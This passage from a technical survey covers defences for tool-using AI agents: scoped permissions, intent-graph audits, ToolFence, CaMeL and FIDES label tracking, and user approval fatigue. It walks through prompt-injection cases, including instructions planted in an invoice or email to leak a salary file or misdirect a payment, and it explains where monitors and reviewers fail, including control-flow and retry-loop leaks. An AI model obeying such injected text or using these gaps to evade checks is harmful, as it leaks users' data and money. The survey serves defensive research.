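Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the invoice. An instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger fails because the policy doesn't include an email tool. A payment to the attacker's account fails because the recipient must match the supplier's record, and a second payment fails because the policy allows only one. If the model tries to pay before it has read an invoice, the call fails because there is no total for the amount to match.

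But if the attacker has raised the invoice total from €400 to €4,000, the payment satisfies every rule in the table. A standing limit on payments might still catch this in-policy misuse.

### Choosing scopes with MiniScope

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-written policies require security expertise, and that a language model deciding what to allow can't give a rigorous guarantee. Their framework instead uses ordinary code to choose permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders OAuth scopes by containment, so that permission to read and write files ranks above permission only to read them. It then decides which scopes to grant by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables.

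A simple version of such a program works as follows. Let *T* be the set of calls that the task needs and *c*(*s*) the cost of granting scope *s*, with higher costs for more dangerous scopes. The program finds a set of scopes *S* that minimises

Σ *c*(*s*), summed over all *s* ∈ *S*,

on the condition that some scope in *S* covers each call in *T*. If `files.read` costs 1 and `files` (which also allows writing) costs 3, a task that only reads invoices gets `files.read`.

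Containment doesn't always determine which scope to choose. If the company keeps its invoices in both a mailbox and a file store, the agent could use either `mail.read` or `files.read`, and neither scope contains the other. The choice then depends on the cost model, which might assign both the same cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best solution is unique. The solver's choice matters to the company because `mail.read` exposes all its mail and `files.read` exposes all its files. The third row of the invoice policy would still need a separate check, since services rarely offer a scope for paying one particular account.

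### The intent-graph audit

In Shavit's audit, the language model GPT-5.2 writes a plan for each task. The model receives the request, the agent's system message and the full tool catalogue, but no tool results. The plan is a graph in which each node is a goal with its permitted tools and any conditions on their arguments. An arrow from one node to another means the first must come before the second. The prompt includes a warning that the audit will block every tool missing from the plan.

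Ordinary code then compares each call with the graph. It blocks calls to tools outside the plan and calls made out of order, and it flags calls whose arguments break a condition. The check takes a median of 5.7 microseconds per call. Drafting the graph, which happens once per task, takes a median of 3.6 seconds.

The drafting model may restrict an argument only to values that the request itself determines. For the invoice request, the graph could require the agent to read the invoice before paying, but it wouldn't restrict the account number, so a payment to the attacker could pass the audit. In the AgentDojo tests, 61% of the nodes had no conditions on arguments. The audit also allows any step to be repeated, so it wouldn't stop the agent from paying twice.

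Shavit used 21 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks for development and kept the other 76 for the final test, so that design choices wouldn't be fitted to the tasks that produced the results. The model drafted three graphs for each task, and the results are averages over the three. The table gives attack success at the first harmful step, meaning the first malicious call that does more than read the user's own data:

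| Policy | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | none | none |
| List of permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The full audit's headline attack success rate of 3.3% counts the first malicious call of any kind, including reads. Shavit introduced the harmful-step measure after seeing that exempting reads changes which call comes first, and reports both measures.

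Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Rules about order add little and interrupt many ordinary tasks, because agents often take the same steps in a different sequence. The list itself was incomplete for about 15% of ordinary tasks, which needed a tool that the plan had omitted.

Shavit presents the version in the last row as the best compromise, with 8.8% of ordinary tasks blocked and 4.3% attack success. However, these two figures rest on different assumptions. The 4.3% assumes that the audit also stops flagged calls, which interrupts 25.4% of ordinary tasks. If it stopped only blocked calls, attack success would return to about 9.6%.

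A much simpler defence did nearly as well. In AgentDojo's tool filter, a model reads the task description before the agent starts and gives it only the relevant tools. Attack success on the same 76 tasks was 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence, a difference of two tasks. These figures come from complete runs, in which the agent could adapt to having fewer tools, whereas the audit's come from replayed logs. Shavit estimates benign utility for the compromise version of the audit at 48.7% if every flag counts as a failure and 61.4% if only blocks do. A live agent might recover from some of these interruptions, but he does not claim that the audit beats the filter.

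He also ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The model followed none of the 20 injected instructions even without a defence, so the audit could not improve on that. The replayed logs come from a much older model, so the results mainly apply to models that are as easy to mislead.

### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the expected tool with a different argument, such as a payment to the wrong account. Before the agent starts, GPT-4.1-mini turns the user's request into a set of permissions. It receives tool definitions that someone has already reviewed, rather than the descriptions that third-party servers supply, so a poisoned description can't influence the permissions.

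Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it has and how many times the agent may use it. It also classifies each argument as fixed, derived or free. A fixed value must match the request or a trusted record, a derived value must appear in the output of a particular earlier call, and the agent chooses a free value. In the invoice policy, the supplier's record fixes the recipient, the amount is derived from the invoice, and a payment reference could be free.

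The component that checks calls is based on a Petri net and doesn't use a language model. A Petri net models a process in which a step can happen only when the right tokens are in place. Permission to pay the invoice is one token, and a successful payment uses it up. Tool results can supply a value for a derived argument but can't create a token.

With the model Qwen3-max as the agent, the results were:

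| Benchmark and type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: instructions in tool results and memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: tool poisoning | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

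The average time across 200 AgentDojo runs rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. The argument checks matter most for security. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed them in a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

In their tests, AgentDojo's tool filter also limited attacks on Qwen3-max to a 1.5% success rate, but it reduced benign utility from 66.3% to 48.3%. In the logs that Shavit analysed, the same kind of filter did not reduce utility. The loss of utility probably depends on how well the model that picks the tools can predict what the task needs. The filter was also weaker against attacks that keep the expected tool and change its argument, as expected, since it does not check arguments.

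### When the agent has to read first

A policy written at the start of a task can't anticipate everything. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent should invite a person named in a message from Bob. The policy should allow the agent to invite only that person, but nobody can write that permission until the agent has read the message. In another example, a web service reports that its address for invoices no longer exists, and the agent proposes to use a new one, which may be the correct replacement or a source that an attacker controls. The task fails if the policy can't change, but allowing changes lets outside data influence what the agent may do.

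A policy can fix the source of a value instead of the value itself, as the invoice policy does. In *ROPE* (2026), a model reads the request and trusted account facts, then decides which sources are acceptable for each sensitive argument. It never reads tool results. The agent can then find new values and reorder its steps without changing the policy. This works only if the source is reliable. If the policy accepts an account number from the invoice, anyone who can alter the invoice can choose who gets paid.

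Another approach is to exempt harmless calls from the policy. Shavit classified 44 of AgentDojo's 69 tools as local reads, which look up the user's own data and have no outside effect. Exempting them from the full audit reduced the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2% and left attack success at the harmful step unchanged. Web page fetches must stay under the policy because the address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted that tool too, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The exemption depends on every tool being classified correctly, and it still permits the unnecessary reading of private data that Zhang and colleagues measured.

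A second model can also review calls that the policy rejects. The reviewer in Shavit's system sees the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results. In the version that checks tools and arguments and exempts local reads, it approved 7 of 28 flagged calls from ordinary tasks and none of the 226 harmful ones, and added about 3.6 seconds per call. Withholding tool results protects the reviewer from most injected text, though an attacker can still put text in a call's arguments. It also prevents the reviewer from checking whether an account number came from the right invoice, which may be why it rejected so many legitimate calls. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to deceive the reviewer.

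ToolFence has a similar reviewer, which can add a limited-use permission for the proposed call. The agent must then make the call again, and the monitor checks it as usual. Without these added permissions, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack in the ASB test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence (40.1%), while attack success hardly changed. The long attacks in AgentLAB showed that the reviewer may approve too much when an attacker spreads instructions over several records so that a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the work.

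Li, Cao and Xiao also tested how narrow an added permission has to be, using 285 unauthorized calls. When a permission specified only the tool, the monitor let through about 89% of them. When it also specified the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses, the monitor let through only five. Most of the improvement came from limiting the stage and the number of uses, but the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test, so its mix of calls doesn't match that of real attacks. All five remaining calls came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Checking the source of a value can't help when the user has been deceived. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related risk for systems that derive permissions from natural language, where a manipulated prompt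 may request more than the user intended.

A stricter rule is to allow a dangerous tool only after a trusted event. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give each tool *i* a set *R*ᵢ of facts needed to run it and a set *α*ᵢ of facts that authorize it. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, a tool that can change or send something becomes available only when

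*R*ᵢ ⊆ *s* and *α*ᵢ ⊆ *s*.

For `send_money`, *α*ᵢ might contain the fact that the user has confirmed the payment. Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation dialog, may establish such facts. In the researchers' tests, this rule stopped injected calls to high-risk tools that the agent wasn't yet authorized to use, and the agents still completed tasks that required authorization. The protection failed when injected text could forge the facts. The rule also doesn't check a call's arguments, so after a genuine confirmation the agent could still pay the wrong account.

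Designers can also limit an agent's permissions in advance. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) predicts which permissions a coding task will need before the agent has read the repository, and uses the prediction as a ceiling for the whole task. When the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it can pass on only permissions derived from that ceiling. The ceiling limits the damage from a bad decision during the task, but it blocks legitimate work if it is too low and offers little protection if it is too high.

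The choice of rule matters when, for example, the supplier's invoice contains a note that its bank account has changed, and the agent proposes to pay the new account:

| Rule | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| The recipient must come from the supplier's record | Blocked, even if the supplier really has changed banks |
| The recipient may come from the invoice | Allowed, even if an attacker wrote the note |
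| A reviewer without access to tool results decides | Depends on the reviewer, which can't see the note |
| `send_money` becomes available once the user confirms the payment | Allowed after confirmation, unless another check compares the account |
| A person approves every expansion, as Progent can require | Depends on whether the person questions the new account |

A supplier's real change of bank and a fraudulent one can look identical in the invoice. To tell them apart, someone has to check a source outside the task, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

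Any permission added during a task should also expire. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing individual calls from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a permission, and a system can do the first without the second. In ToolFence, a payment permission expires after one use. However, ToolFence stores the form of each permission its reviewer approves, without the values, and reuses that form in later sessions. This halved reviews in the ASB test, from 1.8 to 0.9 per task, but a mistaken approval could also apply to later tasks.

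## Labels that follow data between tools

Ana's agent has a FileSystem server that may read her work folder and a mail server that may write to anyone in her address book. She asks the agent to answer the latest email from a customer who wants to know when an order will arrive. The email also contains a planted instruction to read `salaries.csv` and paste its contents into the reply. The agent reads the file, which is in the permitted folder, and sends the reply to a permitted address. Each call follows its server's rules and would pass a gateway's per-call check, but together they leak the salaries. A policy derived from the task might have prevented the leak by leaving out `read_file`, but not if the answer needed another file from the same folder.

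Phones have the same gap. Becker, Breuer and Hollick point out in *P-Box* (2026) that once an Android app has permission to read the user's location, the operating system can't control what the app does with it, and nearly every app can reach the internet. Their modified Android gives the app a reference to the data instead of the data itself, and asks the user to approve each flow from a source to a destination. Researchers working on agents have turned to a related, older idea, information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formulated mathematically in 1976. It attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label whenever the data is about to leave.

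### How labels combine

A label for Ana's agent needs two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read a value. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have written or influenced it. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of permitted readers of a value *x*, and let *U*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is untrusted and 0 if it is trusted. A value *y* computed from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ inherits both parts:

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

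*U*(*y*) = max(*U*(*x*₁), …, *U*(*x*ₙ))

So a summary of two documents is open only to people who may read both, and one untrusted document makes the whole summary untrusted.

Suppose the agent proposes to send a message *m* to a set of recipients *D*. Let *c* be the decision to make this call, including the choice of recipients. The program around the model allows the call only if

*D* ⊆ *R*(*m*) and *U*(*c*) = 0.

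These conditions are simplified versions of policies in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). A stricter policy would also require *U*(*m*) = 0.

A language model can mix anything in its context into its answer, and ordinary code can't tell which sentences had an effect. The simplest safe rule therefore gives each model output the combined label of the whole context. For Ana's agent, with Ben as the colleague who runs the payroll, the labels develop like this:

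| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Everyone | Yes |
| The customer's email | Ana, the customer | No |
| Context after reading the email | Ana, the customer | No |
| `salaries.csv` | Ana, Ben | Yes |
| Context after reading the file | Ana | No |

The agent can read the file, because reading it has no outside effect. The call to `send_mail` then fails both conditions. The customer is not a permitted reader of the message, and the decision to send it came from an untrusted context.

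Either check would have stopped this leak, but they protect against different things. With the confidentiality check alone, injected text could still make the agent send a rude reply or delete a file, but it couldn't make the agent send the salaries to someone who isn't allowed to see them. With the integrity check alone, confidential data could leave only if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, for example because Ana asked the agent to send the file. Costa and colleagues argue that such a transfer is probably intentional.

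The integrity check also blocks a legitimate reply. Even an email that contains only the question about the order makes the context untrusted, so the agent can't answer it. Designers therefore have to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides which calls to make.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a task runs as follows:

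1. A planning model receives the user's request but no tool results. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a structured value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and works out the labels of anything computed from it.
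5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The function receives the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

For Ana's request, the planning model might write this program, with invented names:

```python
mail  = read_latest_mail(sender="CUSTOMER")
order = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?",
                              mail, OrderNumber)
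date  = get_delivery_date(order)
send_mail(to="CUSTOMER", body=date)
```

The planted instruction now reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can only return an order number, and the plan has no step that reads `salaries.csv`.

Separating the models protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker could still change a value passed to them, such as the order number. Suppose the email leads the quarantined model to return the number of a competitor's order. The plan would then look up the competitor's delivery date and try to send it to the customer. The labels allow only Ana and the competitor to read that record, and only Ana and the customer to read the email. The result depends on both, so only Ana may read it, and the policy denies the call that would send it to the customer.

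The policy for `send_mail` has to accept an untrusted message body here, because the date depends on a number taken from the email. Other policies can be stricter. In the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

### How CaMeL performs in other people's tests

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched on and off. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times, and some of the attack runs did not complete. Counting only completed attack runs, the results were:

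| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks, even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of a task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would normally never include. Adding the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

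Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In the banking setting it completed 6 of 16, the same share that Garby and colleagues found with two other models, which suggests that the policies limit completion more than the models do. Across all four settings, the policies blocked at least 17 tasks. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger planning model would probably complete some of those.

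Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, but a broader test had a similar result. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds, using only feedback on which ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models. Rewriting an injection does little against CaMeL because CaMeL's labels don't depend on the wording.

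CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when the plan reaches that call, so a long plan may make many model and tool calls before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste with CaMeLoT, which checks the plan before anything runs. It turns the plan, a Python program, into a model of all its possible paths and uses a model checker to search those paths for violations. For example, a rule might require that the recipient of a direct message come from a trusted source on every path. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

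This method reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only when the call is made, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole plan, such as requiring the agent to eventually close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. But it allows for any number of loop repetitions, including numbers that could never occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

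### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it has read anything. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose each call after the previous one has finished. Code outside the model compares the label of every tool result with the label of the conversation. If adding the result would make the conversation untrusted, the code stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

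Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her three latest emails as a message to Ben. The calls are:

1. `read_emails` returns the emails, and the program hides their text behind the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise `#read_emails_0`. The summary goes into `#query_llm_0`.
3. The model calls `send_message` with Ben as the recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the message. The program fills in the text just before the call and checks its label.

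The model has received only trusted text, so its decision to write to Ben is trusted even though the summary isn't. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could still spoil the summary, perhaps by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives benign utility for FIDES and for a basic agent that puts every result into its context:

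| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the average result is about 82% without the checks, 41% with them, and 52% with the checks and results hidden in variables. Hiding results in variables recovers roughly a quarter of the loss from the checks. The basic agent does well on travel because most travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and FIDES's result on travel rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The quarantined model also adds turns, which take time and tokens. Costa and colleagues say they did not optimise for this.

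The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's code recorded three successes in the last case, but the researchers inspected these and excluded them for reasons such as the policy allowing the action. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy.

The labels were also unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This covered every place where the benchmark plants an injection, but a company that deploys such a system doesn't know in advance where attackers will write.

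### SAMOS at an MCP gateway

CaMeL and FIDES both replace part of the agent program. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a system that puts the check in a gateway so that hosts need no changes. SAMOS labels tools instead of individual values. A tool's developer or an administrator marks the data the tool reads as high or low in confidentiality, and does the same for the places it writes to. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for each session and updates it after every call.

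The thesis works through a version of the GitHub leak from the NSA's assessment, in which the instruction to copy private data into a public README is in an issue that the user asked the agent to resolve. SAMOS handles it as follows:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `list_issues` on the public repository | Allowed; the session's level becomes low |
| `get_file_contents` on a private repository | Blocked, because the session's level is low |
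| `create_or_update_file` on the public README | The attack never gets this far |

The earlier inheritance rule would have allowed the private read and blocked the later write to the public README. SAMOS stops the attack one step earlier by treating public data as a sign that a stranger may have influenced the agent, which merges confidentiality with integrity. It would also block an agent that a developer has asked to read a public bug report and then fix the private code behind it. Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions when an agent needs both kinds of data, but leaves this to future work.

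A single label per tool also doesn't fit `get_file_contents`, which can read both public and private repositories. The server's developer could split it into two tools, but then the model has to pick the right one. The tool could instead return the repository's level along with the file, but the gateway would receive that label only after the server had read the file, so it would have to hold back the result or restrict the calls that follow.

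SAMOS has only two levels, so it can't express that Ben may see a file but the customer may not. Someone also has to label every tool by hand. The evaluation covers only the GitHub leak, so there are no figures for benign utility, delay or wrongly blocked calls.

### What the guarantee assumes

Information-flow control can provide a stronger guarantee than a filter that looks for suspicious text. If the system works as specified, injected text cannot cause a call that violates the policy, however it is worded. This guarantee depends on several conditions.

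Labels protect data only if the tools are trustworthy. They apply only inside the system that tracks them, so a malicious server that legitimately receives a confidential file can pass it on to anyone. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description would enter the planning model's context as trusted text, and the integrity check wouldn't catch its influence. A sandbox around the server and pinned tool definitions address these attacks, so they are still needed alongside labels.

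The labels also have to be correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. Parts of an email can have separate integrity labels. For example, a mail server can authenticate the sender's address, so an agent could trust the address but not the body.

Finally, the code that tracks the labels must not lose any. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. This mistake is hard to spot because the program still runs normally. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that strong guarantees are difficult in Python because errors can redirect a program and the types of its values are known only when it runs. Labels can also be lost when one agent hands work to another.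 *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and adapts AgentDojo to test them.

The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's tracking is complete, and it calls formalisation a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that secret inputs can't affect public outputs, except by influencing whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a task, but it takes the labels on the data sources as given.

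### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret without ever copying it. Garby and colleagues describe such a leak in CaMeL. This version uses different names:

```python
quiet = True
high  = True
if balance > 10000:
    quiet = False
if quiet:
    high = False
if high:
    send_mail(to="OUTSIDER", body="The balance is high.")
```

Suppose the balance is 12,000. The first condition depends on a secret, so CaMeL labels the new value of `quiet` as secret. The second condition is then false, so the line `high = False` never runs. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on lines that run, so the label on `high` stays public and the policy allows the email. If the balance is 8,000, `high` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can tell the two cases apart even though the balance never appears in a message.

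An attacker can't cause this leak by putting the program in an email, because the planning model writes the plan before anyone reads the email. The leak happens only if the planning model produces such code by mistake or because someone has compromised it. LLMbda prevents the leak by stopping a program that tries to change public state after branching on a secret condition.

Secrets can also leak through CaMeL's retry loop. When a plan fails, code outside the interpreter lets the planning model try again. Whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Nothing tracks the information that carries over between attempts, and a program that controlled the loop could extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

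Costa and colleagues deliberately accept that an observer may infer private information from the order or choice of an agent's calls. Their system, FIDES, guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a call. Preventing such inferences as well would in practice forbid almost any public action after the agent has read something private. The weaker guarantee is a sensible choice for an assistant that reads mail and writes to people all day, provided nobody mistakes it for complete secrecy.

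### When labels spread too far

Labels only become more restrictive as data is combined. After enough steps, everything in an agent's context may be untrusted and readable only by the user. This is why the basic agent in the FIDES tests did so badly on the Slack tasks once the policy checks were on. A single unnecessary read can make the context untrusted. In one Slack task, FIDES's model did this by listing all the channels, even though the request already named the channel.

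More precise tracking helps somewhat. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it inherits fewer restrictions. *APPA* (2026) focuses on recovering after a label blocks a step. Its system gives the agent a remedy plan and can continue the work in a separate branch. On one of its benchmarks, utility was 35.0% without the remedy plans and 56.5% without the branches, and no attacks succeeded in either case.

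Some tasks can't succeed unless someone removes a label. Removing a restriction on who can read a value is called declassification, and marking an untrusted value as trusted is called endorsement. Ana could do either herself, for instance by confirming that the customer may see a document. This is the most direct method, but each confirmation adds to the approval requests users already face.

FIDES can also relax the rules automatically, according to how much information a value can carry. If the quarantined model may only answer yes or no, an attacker who controls the answer controls one bit. With a choice from *n* fixed options, the limit is log₂ *n* bits. A policy could therefore let a yes-or-no answer influence an important call but block free text from the same email.

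However, the limit applies to each answer separately. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, so a policy would need to count answers over the whole task. Even one yes-or-no answer can do a lot of harm if it decides whether to pay a bill. Costa and colleagues left the fixed answer types out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them, so their results provide little evidence of how well this method works.

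Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements into its program before the agent reads any outside data. On the banking tasks, this raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs with endorsements allowed. A reviewer can see in the program text exactly where the plan relaxes the rules, but the proof does not rule out a model endorsing too much.

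### Plans that depend on untrusted text

In some tasks, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something an outsider may have written. Costa and colleagues report what percentage of AgentDojo's tasks are like this, which works out to 20 of the 97. The share is small for office work and travel but over 40% for banking and Slack.

The risk is manageable when untrusted data can only affect which of a few fixed actions the agent takes. If Ana asks the agent to check her mail for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the quarantined model can return yes or no, and the agent then creates the event or stops. CaMeL's planning model can write the same choice into its program as a condition. Somebody who sends Ana a fake request can put a meeting in her calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

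An open-ended request removes this limit. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases for requests like this, and in 63.9% or fewer for requests that name the action. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner, which must commit to a plan first, wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool when asked to read a file and follow its instructions. The file's text could then select any of those tools, and an attack succeeded this way when CaMeL's policies were off. The planner had followed the rule that it never reads untrusted text, but its plan gave that text nearly as much control as if it had read it.

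In both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent in the banking tests, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way, and Debenedetti and colleagues place it outside their threat model. As with the altered invoice in the previous section, the agent does what the user asked, and a rule strict enough to stop the payment would also block payment of genuine bills.

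## The work that permissions demand of users and developers

Most of the mechanisms described so far need a person to decide when their rules don't settle a case. AgentBound prompts the user for the directories a server may read, an OAuth client opens a consent page, Progent can send a wider policy to a reviewer, and Ana may have to confirm that a customer can see a document. People also have to write the rules, keep them current, and trace failed tasks to the rules that blocked them. This work affects security as well as convenience, because someone who is tired of answering requests may approve anything.

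### Android's permission dialogs

Android used to list an app's permissions at installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (2012) combined an online survey of 308 Android users with a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of people paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

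Android 6.0 let users grant permissions individually. Becker and colleagues describe the present system, in which an app still declares its sensitive permissions in a manifest, but Android asks the user when the app first tries to use one. Android withdraws the permission if the user doesn't use the app for several months. The newer dialogs give users more context, but Becker and colleagues cite research in which most users still misjudged what their apps could access.

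Agents make the problem harder because a coding agent may propose hundreds of commands in a session, each with different arguments, while a phone app requests camera access once. If the host asks for permission each time a command is about to run, the user sees the context for each decision but also gets hundreds of prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve one request after another. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee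 felt that the prompts cancelled out the agent's speed, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

About three quarters of the respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This approach is a reasonable defence against deleted files but a poor one against leaks, which can start with a harmless-looking read, as the theft of Ana's salary file did.

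A tired user can also switch off future prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 agent users before an experiment and found that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, while only 3 read them carefully. In the ordinary interface, this choice permits every later call to the tool. The paper's system, ConLeash, applies the approval only within a boundary, such as a particular resource, so a careless approval permits less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also warns that always-allow options widen what users trust without making this visible to them.

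Reading a permission prompt carefully may not help if it leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do to the files (some reports involve both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

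### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic has published the largest measurements, all from its own product, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a 93% approval rate for permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate with the 39% of plans that users reject, but people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with security.

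An experiment in the later article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts.

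People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those that a model referred to them, and a third set its own rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting.

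| Who decides | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 129 s, including writing the rules | 39.6% |

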